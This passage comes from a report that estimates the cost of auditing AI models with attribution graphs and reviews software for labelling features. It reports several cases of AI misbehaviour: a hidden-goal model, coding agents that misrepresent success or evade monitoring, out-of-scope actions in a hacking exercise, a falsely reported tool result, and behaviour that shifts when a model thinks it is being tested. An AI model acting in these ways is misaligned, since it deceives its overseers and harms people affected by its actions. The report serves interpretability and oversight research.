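Diminishing returns from grouping more features are the best argument for stopping early. Birardi and Paulo's software grouped 458 features of the Dallas graph, about 22 times as many as the human annotator did, but completeness rose only from 0.70 to 0.83. The share of influence running from the prompt to the output through grouped features rose more, from 30% to 53%, but this is still a modest gain for so many more features.

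Patel and colleagues found a similar result for the number of groups. Their language model produced 7.1 groups on average when it annotated only the 50 most influential features of a graph, and 8.3 when it annotated all of them. The hundreds of extra features added about one group, which suggests that an analyst who reads the top 50 will find most of the main ideas. However, their instructions to the model were that new groups should be rare after the first 50, which weakens this evidence.

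A more serious problem is that an analyst may find the expected mechanism and stop. This could have happened with Lindsey and colleagues' hidden-goal model, which had been rewarded in training for adding chocolate to recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The graph contained the route an investigator would hope to find, from the hidden-goal features to that answer. Suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the explanation would also have passed a test.

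But the route was weak. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, promoted "chocolate" more strongly, without any help from the hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues think that training had given the model a general tendency to mention chocolate whenever recipes came up. Someone who read only the nodes related to the goal would have described a real but minor cause. That may be enough to tell whether the hidden goal has any influence, but it would be a bad basis for deciding how to fix the model.

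Some omissions remain even if the analyst reads the whole attribution graph, because it shows only active features and sometimes the important fact is that a feature was inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". An analyst who suspects that an inactive feature matters needs at least one more prompt.

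### Longer prompts

Most published graphs cover a sentence or two. Longer prompts enlarge the graph quickly, because every token brings its own active features and each feature can link to many later ones. If n is the number of tokens and a is the average number of active features per token, then:

active features ≈ a × n

possible links < (a × n)² / 2

Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the number of active features and roughly quadruples the number of possible links between them. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, ten tokens give 2,350 features and up to 2.8 million links. A thousand tokens would give 235,000 features and up to 28 billion links.

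An analyst reads only the nodes that remain after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues note that how much pruning removes depends on prompt length, but they don't say how. If the usual tenth of the nodes remained at every length, a 100-token prompt would leave 2,350 nodes, which would take 39 hours to read at a minute each, and a 1,000-token prompt would take nearly 400 hours.

Those totals are probably too high. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that pruned graphs often keep nodes from every layer only at the last token, and usually keep only lower-layer nodes at earlier tokens. Lower-layer features tend to be easy to interpret. The same feature also often appears on several neighbouring tokens with similar links, so an analyst can label it once and move on. How much time this saves on a long document is unknown, since nobody seems to have published reading times for prompts of different lengths.

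Software can also limit the size of the graph. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts from the output, works back through the most influential nodes, and stops after a set number. With a limit of 100 nodes, labelling would take about as long for a page as for a sentence. But the algorithm counts every unexplored node as an error, so 100 nodes would probably explain less of the output for a page than for a sentence.

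There is little evidence from long contexts. Lindsey and colleagues graphed one reply about 50 words into a conversation, and Neuronpedia has since added an interface for long prompts. A modern model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words. Anthropic expected in 2025 that handling reasoning of that length would require improving both the method and how people interpret the graphs, perhaps with help from AI.

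## From one prompt to an audit of a frontier model

Lindsey and colleagues reported that they could explain about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, an auditor who needs 100 explained prompts would have to attempt around 400, and the 300 failures would take working time too. The size of the whole audit depends on how many prompts it takes to understand one behaviour and how many behaviours the auditor wants to cover.

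### The cost of one explained prompt

Suppose an analyst attempts N prompts. A share p of them (the yield) end in an explanation and take h_s hours each, and the others fail and take h_f hours each. The successes take pN × h_s hours in total and the failures take (1 − p)N × h_f. Dividing the sum by the number of successes, pN, gives the hours per explained prompt:

H = h_s + ((1 − p) / p) × h_f

The fraction (1 − p) / p is the number of failures for each success, which is three when the yield is one quarter. If every attempt takes two hours, each explained prompt requires 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 hours. If the analyst abandons failures after half an hour, it requires 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 hours. In the table, a success always takes two hours and only the yield varies.

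| Yield | Failures per success | Hours per explained prompt, failures take 2 hours | Hours per explained prompt, failures take half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 20 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The figures of 8 and 3.5 hours are probably a bit low, because the two hours for a success leave out testing. Allowing two more hours to test each success raises them to 10 and 5.5 hours. The yield may also be too high. It counts prompts that gave "satisfying insight", a looser standard than passing an intervention test, and Lindsey and colleagues say they find it hard to quantify. They also studied a small model on prompts they had picked themselves. No one knows whether the yield would still be a quarter for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in the middle of a long task.

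Half an hour is a plausible cut-off, since the key mechanisms can show up within ten minutes when a graph works. But an analyst who gives up early will also drop some prompts that would have worked. Suppose the cut-off discards half of the successes. The yield falls to an eighth, so there are seven failures for each success, and each success takes 2 + 7 × 0.5 = 5.5 hours, still less than the 8 hours without a cut-off. On these numbers, giving up early saves time unless it discards more than about two-thirds of the successes. However, the remaining explanations will come from the easier prompts, which is a problem for an auditor who wants a fair sample.

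An average yield also hides differences between behaviours. If the yield is 45% for half of an auditor's behaviours and 5% for the other half, the average is still 25%. At two hours per attempt, an explained prompt takes 4.4 hours in the first half and 40 in the second. That averages 22 hours, compared with 8 if every behaviour had a 25% yield. Yields probably vary like this in real audits, because failures have systematic causes. If the interesting step happens in the attention layers, as it did with the multiple-choice questions, trying another question of the same kind won't help much.

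### From one run to a general rule

Lindsey and colleagues point out in their joint review that a graph of a single run can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y for any two numbers. An analyst might find a feature for numbers ending in 7 and another for numbers ending in 9, which together promote a sum ending in 6. This would explain 57 + 39 well, but would not show what the model does with 58 + 31. They suggest studying many related prompts and working out what they have in common.

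*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how misleading a single prompt can be. Goodfire made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the small model GPT-2 should complete with a number above 11. Its researchers then ran the same sentence with about 100 different starting years to find out what the influential features did in general.

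One feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and it promoted endings from about 10 to 30. Another, the strongest input to the answer "18", promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it would push the model towards 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. An analyst who saw only the 1711 prompt could reasonably have labelled both features "say a number above 11", which would be too broad for the first and wrong for the second.

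These extra runs needed little reading, because a script recorded what each feature did. But a script can only follow features that someone has already chosen, and Goodfire chose them from the 1711 graph. If the model uses other features for 1790, finding them takes another graph. Explaining a behaviour therefore seems to require explaining several prompts in detail, then doing a larger number of runs that need little reading to check which other prompts each explanation covers.

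The number of prompts an analyst needs to explain depends on the behaviour. In the hidden-goal model that tended to recommend chocolate, features for the reward model's flaws were active in every conversation in the usual human-assistant format. An analyst who found them in one graph could confirm this by quickly scanning other conversations. It is much harder to check whether a mechanism generalises when the transcoder has split it into many narrow features, because the features active on one prompt may not reappear on the next. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues describe the amount of generalisation they can detect in the Claude study as only a lower bound. Nobody seems to have established a typical number of prompts, so the 10 and 50 per behaviour used below are assumptions.

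### Two illustrative audits

The total is a simple product:

total hours = number of behaviours × explained prompts per behaviour × H

Developers' tests give a rough idea of how many behaviours an auditor might want to cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the test results released with the model in February, reports more than twenty measures of alignment, such as sycophancy and deception of users. The automated tests behind those scores start from about 770 scenario descriptions. A list of 20 behaviours would roughly match the measures, and a list of 500 would be closer to treating each scenario separately.

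| | Small audit | Large audit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 20 | 500 |
| Explained prompts per behaviour | 10 | 50 |
| Explained prompts in total | 200 | 25,000 |
| Attempted prompts, at a yield of 25% | 800 | 100,000 |
| Hours, if failures take 2 hours | 1,600 | 200,000 |
| Hours, if failures take half an hour | 700 | 87,500 |
| Analyst-years of 1,800 hours | 0.9 or 0.4 | 111 or 49 |
| Cost at $300,000 per analyst-year | $270,000 or $120,000 | $33 million or $15 million |

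Both audits are illustrations. The $300,000 is an assumed round figure for salary and overheads, and the cost of each audit is proportional to it. That cost excludes computing and the training of the transcoder.

One analyst could finish the small audit within a year, and a team of 5 to 11 could finish it in a month if each person worked 150 hours. The large audit would need about 580 to 1,330 analysts to finish in a month. A rich developer might pay the $33 million, but it would struggle to find enough trained people. The Claude study has 27 authors, and not all of them spent their time reading graphs. A new model would also need a new transcoder, so analysts would have to repeat much of the labelling.

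The fiftieth prompt for a behaviour will probably take less time than the first, and automation could cut the hours further. But the calculation does not include the time needed to compare the 50 explanations and decide whether they describe one mechanism or several.

### Which input matters most

Because the total is a product, doubling the number of behaviours or the number of prompts per behaviour doubles it. Some inputs are much more uncertain than others, however. The next table shows the effect of varying one input at a time across a plausible range while the others stay fixed, starting from a yield of 25% and two hours per attempt.

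| Input | Range | Hours per explained prompt | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of behaviours | 20 to 500 | 8 | 25 times |
| Explained prompts per behaviour | 10 to 50 | 8 | 5 times |
| Yield | 50% down to 10% | 4 to 20 | 5 times |
| Time spent on a failure | half an hour to 2 hours | 3.5 to 8 | 2.3 times |
| Time spent on a success | 1 to 4 hours | 7 to 10 | 1.4 times |

Researchers most often report the time an analyst spends on a successful prompt, but here that figure matters least. Cutting it from two hours to one would reduce the total analyst time per explained prompt, including failed attempts, from 8 hours to 7. Raising the yield from a quarter to a half would reduce the total to 4. Faster reading matters more if analysts already abandon failures quickly, since halving the time per success then reduces the total from 3.5 hours to 2.5.

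The number of behaviours affects the estimate more than anything about the method, and it depends mostly on the audit's purpose. Two auditors who agree about hours and yields could still give estimates a hundred times apart, because one has a short list of worries to check and the other wants to understand the model.

### An audit as a sample

An auditor who works through a list will miss anything that nobody put on the list. To look for surprises, the auditor could instead draw prompts at random from those the model receives and explain them one by one. Suppose some mechanism plays a part in a share f of all prompts. The chance that a random prompt doesn't involve it is 1 − f, so the chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a probability c of meeting the mechanism at least once, the auditor needs

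n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a mechanism present in 1% of prompts and a 95% chance of meeting it, the formula gives 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 explained prompts. At 8 hours each that is about 2,400 hours, or a year and four months of one analyst's time. For rare mechanisms, n is close to 3 divided by f, so a mechanism that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much work.

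Some bad behaviour occurs far more than 1% of the time, at least in difficult tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave to Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Rates are lower in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2%, with a similar rate for evading monitoring.

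Some internal states are rarer still. During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic estimated that a feature for panic and anxiety was genuinely active in about 0.5% of episodes, and one class of features representing being tested in about 0.1%. The table shows how many prompts an auditor would need to explain at each rate, counting each session or episode as one prompt.

| Frequency | Where a rate like this occurs | Explained prompts for a 95% chance | Hours at 8 each | Hours at 3.5 each |
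|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Unsanctioned actions in the UK hacking exercise | 13 | 104 | 46 |
| 2% | Severe misrepresentation of success in coding sessions | 149 | 1,192 | 522 |
| 1% | Worked example | 299 | 2,392 | 1,047 |
| 0.5% | Panic feature during training | 598 | 4,784 | 2,093 |
| 0.1% | Features for being tested during training | 2,995 | 23,960 | 10,483 |

Treating a session as one prompt understates the work, because a graph explains a single output token and a coding session can contain thousands. As an invented example, suppose 2% of sessions are affected, and the bad decision shows up at 5 of the 5,000 tokens in each affected session. A random token then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of showing the bad decision, and an auditor sampling at random would need to explain about 150,000 tokens. In practice, an auditor would first look for the moment in each session when something went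 wrong, but then the audit depends on noticing the problem in the model's visible behavior.

Random sampling also makes sense only for mechanisms that nobody has identified yet. Once researchers know which feature to look for, software can check for it in every transcript in a set, which is how Anthropic got the rates for panic and for awareness of being tested.

### Why 299 is too few

The calculation treats the explained prompts as a random sample of all prompts, but the failures probably aren't random. For example, if a mechanism works mainly through attention, prompts that involve it are less likely to be explained.

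Suppose the yield is 5% on prompts that involve the mechanism and 25% on the others. The mechanism is present in 1% of the prompts the auditor attempts, but in only about 0.2% of those the auditor manages to explain:

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 0.002

The auditor now needs 1,485 explained prompts instead of 299, which would take nearly 12,000 hours at 8 hours each. If the yield on the relevant prompts is zero, no number of explained prompts will be enough. Abandoning hard graphs after half an hour could make this bias worse, since an unfamiliar mechanism may take longer to recognise.

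The calculation also assumes that an analyst who encounters the mechanism will notice it. If the analyst notices it only half the time, the effective frequency falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the number of prompts needed rises from 299 to 598. With both problems together, the requirement is about 2,970 explained prompts and 24,000 hours, ten times the original figure. The 5% and the half are invented but not extreme. Lindsey and colleagues see "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

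For the same reason, they think an audit that finds nothing should change anyone's mind only a little. An auditor might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model contains some dangerous mechanism. If the audit had a 95% chance of catching such a mechanism, a clean result would lower that estimate to about 0.6%. With a 50% chance of catching it, the estimate would fall only to about 5%. With a 20% chance, it would stay above 8%, so the auditor could spend thousands of hours and end up nearly as worried as before.

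### How large real audits are

Real audits mostly use other methods, and some of these work well without a graph for every suspicious answer. The hidden-goal model in the Claude study came from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), in which four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three teams found it. Those three could inspect the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing its goal, and looked for telling features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activity into readable features without tracing how one affects another.

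By 2026, developers were testing their models on a scale that no team of people could match by hand. Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations of Claude Opus 4.6, repeating each of about 770 scenarios three times. In each investigation, a second AI model played the user, invented documents and tool results, and tried to bring out bad behaviour. At 8 hours per explanation, explaining one output from each investigation would take 19,200 hours, or nearly 11 analyst-years. Explaining one output for each of the roughly 100,000 queries in these investigations would take 444 analyst-years.

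Even so, Anthropic considers 100,000 queries few compared with the model's actual use, and says the tests are "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". It also used AI to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and flag the worrying ones. Two further audits ran for about fifty rounds. In each round, software launched twenty investigators at once, gathered their findings and chose twenty new directions for the next round.

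Researchers from a range of backgrounds still spent many person-days thinking up the scenarios. When Anthropic tried its system on models it had deliberately made dangerous, the scores alone couldn't always distinguish those models from ones that were merely erratic, so a human had to read the transcripts.

The tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were similar in size. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a page from an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored them on roughly 30 dimensions. Another page of the summary, *Section 4a*, describes a 24-hour round of alignment tests before Anthropic made the model available in its internal agent tools. A team from several departments ran about 12 assessments in parallel but missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only later.

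A time limit like that leaves very little time for manual circuit analysis. If a dozen analysts had each spent eight hours of that day on graphs, they would have explained about 12 prompts in total, or 27 if they had abandoned failures early. Outside testers often have little time as well. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days, enough for one analyst to explain between three and seven prompts. Apollo Research got access to two early versions of the same model but declined to give a formal assessment, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested and because better experiments would have taken too long to develop.

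Searches for a known kind of problem can be much larger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which the company's models had reached the open internet by mistake. A first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that turned out to have had internet access. The next covered about 481 million. A scan that used little compute flagged 9.2 million of these for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed all the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. Explaining one output in each of the 9.2 million transcripts by hand would take about 41,000 analyst-years.

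Developers have also begun to examine the model's internal states on every transcript of an audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, quotes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored how much internal states, such as the belief that the situation was a test, had influenced the model's behavior. On 43% of the transcripts, the judge found evidence that this belief had influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema, the card gives no good estimate of how the model would have behaved without it. Scoring can cover thousands of transcripts because it leaves out most of what an explanation of a single prompt contains, including how the belief led to the choice.

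### Audits that start from a question

Most auditors want to answer specific questions, such as whether a model lied in a particular conversation or why it ignored an instruction, rather than understand everything it does. A few graphs may be enough to answer such questions, which is the best objection to the large totals above. Anthropic's use of attribution graphs on Claude Opus 4.6 fits this objection. It applied them to selected transcripts, and two published cases show what the graphs added.

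In one case, a tool returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers wondered whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. The graph showed two competing routes to the model's answer. One used the tool's output and promoted a number ending in 92. The other used an answer the model had worked out earlier, while reading the question, and promoted a number ending in 91. The second route had the stronger influence, which is a more innocent explanation than a plan to deceive.

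That graph explained only the number. Once the model had written "491", features for deception and false information became active, and two other methods also suggested that the model recognised its report as false. One of them was an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. Combining these results, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't set out to deceive but had then interpreted its own answer as misleading.

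In the other case, the model was working on a geometry problem during training. It kept calculating that the answer was 24 but writing 48, with growing signs of distress. The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for saying 48. In the graph, the answer traced back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem, which supports the idea that it had memorised the wrong answer.

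Each of these questions needed perhaps one successful graph, and a developer can easily find the analyst time for a few dozen such questions. The 1,600 hours of the small audit would be enough for 200. The estimate of 111 analyst-years is irrelevant to this kind of work.

But in both cases somebody already knew something odd had happened. Automated tests had caught the false report, and a review of training transcripts had found the repeated 48s. This approach doesn't help with a mechanism that has never produced a visible symptom, which is where looking inside a model would be most valuable. A handful of good explanations also can't support a general claim that a model has no hidden goals. To support that claim, an auditor still has to sample, which takes many hours.

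An auditor who has to answer a particular question can't swap a failed prompt for an easier one. After the UK hacking exercise, Anthropic examined one of the nine transcripts in depth and then looked at the other eight. Suppose an analyst had picked one important output from each transcript and tried to explain all nine with attribution graphs. At two hours per attempt, this would take only 18 hours. But if a quarter of attempts succeed, the analyst should expect about two explanations, with a 7.5% chance of getting none. The chance of explaining the output from the transcript that mattered most would be one in four. If that attempt failed, the analyst could try a neighbouring token or a shortened version of the prompt, but would then have to argue that the new graph still explains the original decision.

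## Automating the labelling and grouping of features

In these projections, analysts spend much of their time labelling features and grouping them into supernodes (stages 4 and 5). Between late 2025 and mid-2026, three teams published software that does both. The field is still small. Patel and colleagues, who published last, mention only the other two systems as earlier attempts to automate the grouping.

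The systems differ mainly in the evidence they use. Patel and colleagues' software sorts written descriptions of features. ADAG compares neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. Probe prompting measures how features respond to a set of extra prompts.

### Sorting written descriptions

Patel and colleagues looked for the simplest method that works. For each feature in a pruned graph, they give GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, five snippets of text on which the feature was active, along with the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini writes a label of up to five words and a short elaboration. It is instructed to distinguish features that represent a concept from features that make the model under study say it. If the highlighted words in the snippets are "Texas" and the names of Texan towns, the label is "Texas". If they are small words like "in"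 and "from" that come just before the names of capitals, the label is "say capital city".

The grouping step uses these descriptions, the original prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens. GPT-5 mini first sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. It then assigns the rest in batches of 50, mostly to existing groups. In a final pass, it merges groups that mean the same thing on this prompt, moves misplaced features, and dissolves groups that only describe grammar. It also has to distinguish between different senses of a word. For example, the Dallas graph contains a "capital" feature that responds to text about loans and capital markets, which is unrelated to Austin.

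Automated labelling and grouping costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585. A person spending a minute on each feature would need nearly ten hours to read the larger graph. At those prices, annotating all 100,000 attempted prompts in the large audit would cost between $5,000 and $60,000.

To check the quality, the researchers compared their groups with those in the 15 human-annotated reference graphs. They used two scores, both of which start from a one-line description of a group that a language model writes:

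- **Feature detection.** A model sees the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the group. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.
- **Text detection.** A model sees the group's description and ten snippets of text, and has to pick the five that activate features in the group. Guessing would get 50%.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Groups |
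|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 | 6.6 |
| Software, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 | 7.1 |
| Software, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49 | 7.1 |
| Software, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The software and the humans perform about equally on text detection. The software's lead on feature detection is probably less impressive than it looks, because the software groups features by comparing their descriptions and the test measures whether a model can match feature descriptions. A person might group two features because they do the same job on the prompt, even though their descriptions differ.

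The wrong options in the test also come from ungrouped features. Human annotators leave out hundreds of features, including some relevant ones, and these are harder to rule out than the features left over by software that has grouped everything it classified as relevant. This may be why the software's feature detection score rises from 82% to 93% when it works with all the features instead of only the top 200.

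With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the humans scored slightly higher than the software on text detection, at 72.0% to 70.9%. The evidence supports the claim that the software's groups are about as coherent as human ones, but not that they are more coherent.

Individual graphs give a similar impression. The software found a "say summer" group for both the French and Spanish prompts asking for the season after spring. For one of these prompts, the human annotators had only a broader group of words for seasons and times of year.

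The researchers also tested whether the software would find a step they already knew about. For 97 of their 100 two-step questions about capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate state or country. For two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the software had left ungrouped, and for the third, the pruned graph had no such feature.

When GPT-5 mini names a group "Texas", it is probably using evidence from the graph, though it could also produce the name because it learned in training that Dallas is in Texas. Its instructions are to take names only from the feature descriptions, and the groups also passed intervention tests, which would be unlikely if the names were guesses.

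The method works less well when the units are harder to interpret. On the same 100 questions, replacing the transcoder features with the model's raw neurons reduced the share that the software could group from 60% to 22%. For a question about Burlington, the software found a Vermont group among the features but none among the neurons. Labelling that takes little analyst time still depends on a good transcoder or a method better suited to neurons.

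### Grouping neurons by cause and effect

ADAG, a system built by Arora and colleagues, automates the labelling and grouping of features. They ran it mostly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. ADAG needs a set of related prompts instead of just one. It traces each prompt and keeps every neuron whose effect on the model's five most likely answers exceeds a small cut-off.

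Arora and colleagues think that text examples give too narrow a view of what a neuron does, because they highlight only the token where the neuron is active. In Llama, the eight tokens before that one explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also appear much later in the text. The neuron in the lowest layer that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

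ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt:

input attribution from token i = x(i) × ∂m/∂x(i)

output contribution to candidate j = m × ∂y(j)/∂m

Here x(i) is the model's numerical representation of the i-th prompt token, m is the neuron's activation, and y(j) is the model's score for the j-th candidate next token. ∂m/∂x(i) is the rate at which m changes when x(i) changes slightly. The first list estimates how much each prompt token activated the neuron, and the second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate's score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the score for "Austin" and subtracts 0.1 from the score for "Dallas". The neuron then contributes 1.2 to the "Austin" score and −0.3 to the "Dallas" score.

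To decide whether two neurons belong together, the software compares their input lists and their output lists separately. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same pattern and −1 for opposite patterns, and sets any negative value to zero. If a is the similarity of the inputs and b the similarity of the outputs, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

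With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons therefore score highly only if they respond to the same things and have the same effects. This separates a neuron that promotes "Austin" from one that responds to the same words but suppresses "Austin".

The software averages the scores for each pair of neurons over all the prompts where both appear, then runs a standard clustering algorithm. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the output. With k-means, a simpler method, 14.4% did.

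A person has to choose the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues used 64 for questions about capitals, 20 for a study of harmful advice, and 256 for addition. The right number isn't obvious from the data, and an analyst could presumably defend 40 or 100 instead of 64. With 64 clusters, ADAG scored 0.19 on a measure of how well separated the clusters are, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that neighbouring clusters overlap.

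An explainer model describes what activates a cluster, and another describes what the cluster promotes. A simulator model then tries to predict the real numbers from each description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers, so a perfect score is 1. ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the best, and Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the results into a short label.

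The researchers compared the explainer models' descriptions with an expert's for eight groups of features that people had already picked out for the Dallas question. The expert was given the same information as the models.

| Description of | Expert, mean score | Software, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On average, the software described what activates each group about as well as the expert did, and described the group's effects considerably better. But it could write 20 descriptions of each group and keep whichever scored best, and another language model did the scoring. Results also varied widely between groups. The expert's description of what activates "say Austin" scored 0.665 against the software's 0.437, while the software's description of the effects of the "Dallas" group scored 0.946 against the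 expert's 0.610.

When ADAG automated every step, including the clustering, it found clusters whose effects matched what their labels suggested. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin" 96.5% of the time. Setting a cluster labelled "capital city first token" to zero made it answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%.

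Arora and colleagues list results for 25 clusters on this prompt, and removing any one of 22 of them left "Austin" at 94% or higher. Some of those 22 had labels like "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". An analyst who wants to know how the model gets to "Austin" still has to work out which clusters to ignore, although the removal tests make that fairly quick.

The labels aren't always reliable. One cluster is labelled "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in another. One of the longer descriptions begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader".

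The most practical test used a prompt that could get Llama to give harmful medical advice. The research lab Transluce had found the prompt and written about 150 variants with similar meanings, which succeeded between 0% and 88.5% of the time. Nobody had explained why small changes in wording mattered so much. ADAG traced all the variants at the point just before the reply and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters.

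Two clusters mattered most. One seemed to redirect the model towards safe advice, and switching it off raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the replies became incoherent. The other responded to a word of complaint in the prompt, and doubling its activity raised the share of harmful replies to 90%. Across the variants, the first cluster had more influence on prompts that the model handled safely, and the second on prompts that succeeded in drawing harmful replies. An analyst who read a single graph could have found both clusters, but could not have known that they explained the differences between variants.

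Running time is a minor obstacle. The software traced 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors. It also worked on Qwen3 32B, a model four times the size of Llama, and produced a cleaner circuit for the Dallas question.

### Testing features with new prompts

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) uses a method closer to that of a careful analyst, who tries a feature on other inputs when the text examples are ambiguous. Birardi later expanded the paper with Paulo, and both versions use Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder.

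The user first sets an influence threshold that decides which features to study. A language model then reads the prompt and proposes a list of concepts, which the user can edit, and writes a test prompt for each. For "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is", the test prompts include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". The software runs every feature on every test prompt and records where it is most active and how concentrated its activity is. The measure of concentration is

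sparsity = (peak activity − average activity) / peak activity

A feature that peaks at 10 and averages 1 has a sparsity of 0.9, so it responds to one or two tokens. One that peaks at 10 and averages 7 has a sparsity of 0.3 and is active across most of the sentence.

Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles. Birardi chose rules instead of a learned classifier so that users can see why a feature got its role and change the cut-offs if they disagree.

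| Role | Behaviour on the test prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same word at least 80% of the time | A feature for "iPhone" |
| Concept | Peaks on several related words | A feature active on "Hopper", "painter" and "painting" |
| Relationship | Active across much of the sentence, with a sparsity below 0.45 | A feature related to capitals |
| Say X | Peaks on small words such as "is", in layer 7 or later | "Say (founder)", active just before the answer |

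Features with the same role and name form a supernode. To name a "say X" feature, the software finds the nearest content word within seven tokens of the function word. The software's names can be more informative than ordinary automatic labels. For example, Neuronpedia labelled one feature in the Dallas graph "AssemblyCulture", while the test prompts led to the name "(Texas) related". The feature's top text example was a Texas government document.

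Birardi measured the resulting graphs with two scores from Neuronpedia. Replacement is the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that passes through the chosen features. Completeness, used earlier to compare pruning thresholds, is the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for. Features the user left out count as errors in both scores.

Replacement is usually lower than completeness because the unexplained shares compound along a path. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a chosen feature, and that feature gets 80% of its own input from the prompt. Completeness is 0.8, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence on the output passes entirely through explained steps. On Birardi's five prompts, replacement averaged 0.54 and completeness 0.83, down from 0.70 and 0.90 before selection.

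Neither score measures the quality of the labels. Birardi grouped the same features in three ways, and the scores hardly changed, because they depend on which features the user keeps, not on how the user groups them. Birardi also found that features in the software's groups peaked on the same token more often than features grouped by two simpler methods (0.425, against 0.183 and 0.301). But the software uses peak tokens to form its groups, so it should do well on that measure.

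The later version by Birardi and Paulo uses a better test, measuring whether the labels are useful for changing the model's answer. On the Dallas prompt, the software's groups had higher replacement and completeness scores than the hand-made graph. But when the researchers used the groups to push prompts about other states towards "Austin", they succeeded for 40 of 49 states, barely more than the 38 with the human annotator's groups.

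The results look about equal, but the software used an average of 97 features per attempt, compared with only four for the human annotator's groups. The annotator had evidently found a few features that accounted for most of the effect. This matters for understanding a mechanism because four features are much easier to check than 97.

The labels themselves clearly made a difference. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the hand-picked features, they couldn't redirect any states. Using the 100 most influential features without labels, they redirected six states. The labelled groups had seven chances to work, because the researchers tried different combinations such as state plus capital, while the unlabelled features had to go in all at once. However, the extra chances can't fully explain the labelled groups' advantage, since the shuffled labels also had seven.

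Results on other subjects were mixed. The researchers tried to turn prompts about one US state, book, product or painting into prompts about another. They compared labelled features with unlabelled ones that had roughly the same total influence.

| Subject | Pairs | Labelled features | Unlabelled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 4.4% |
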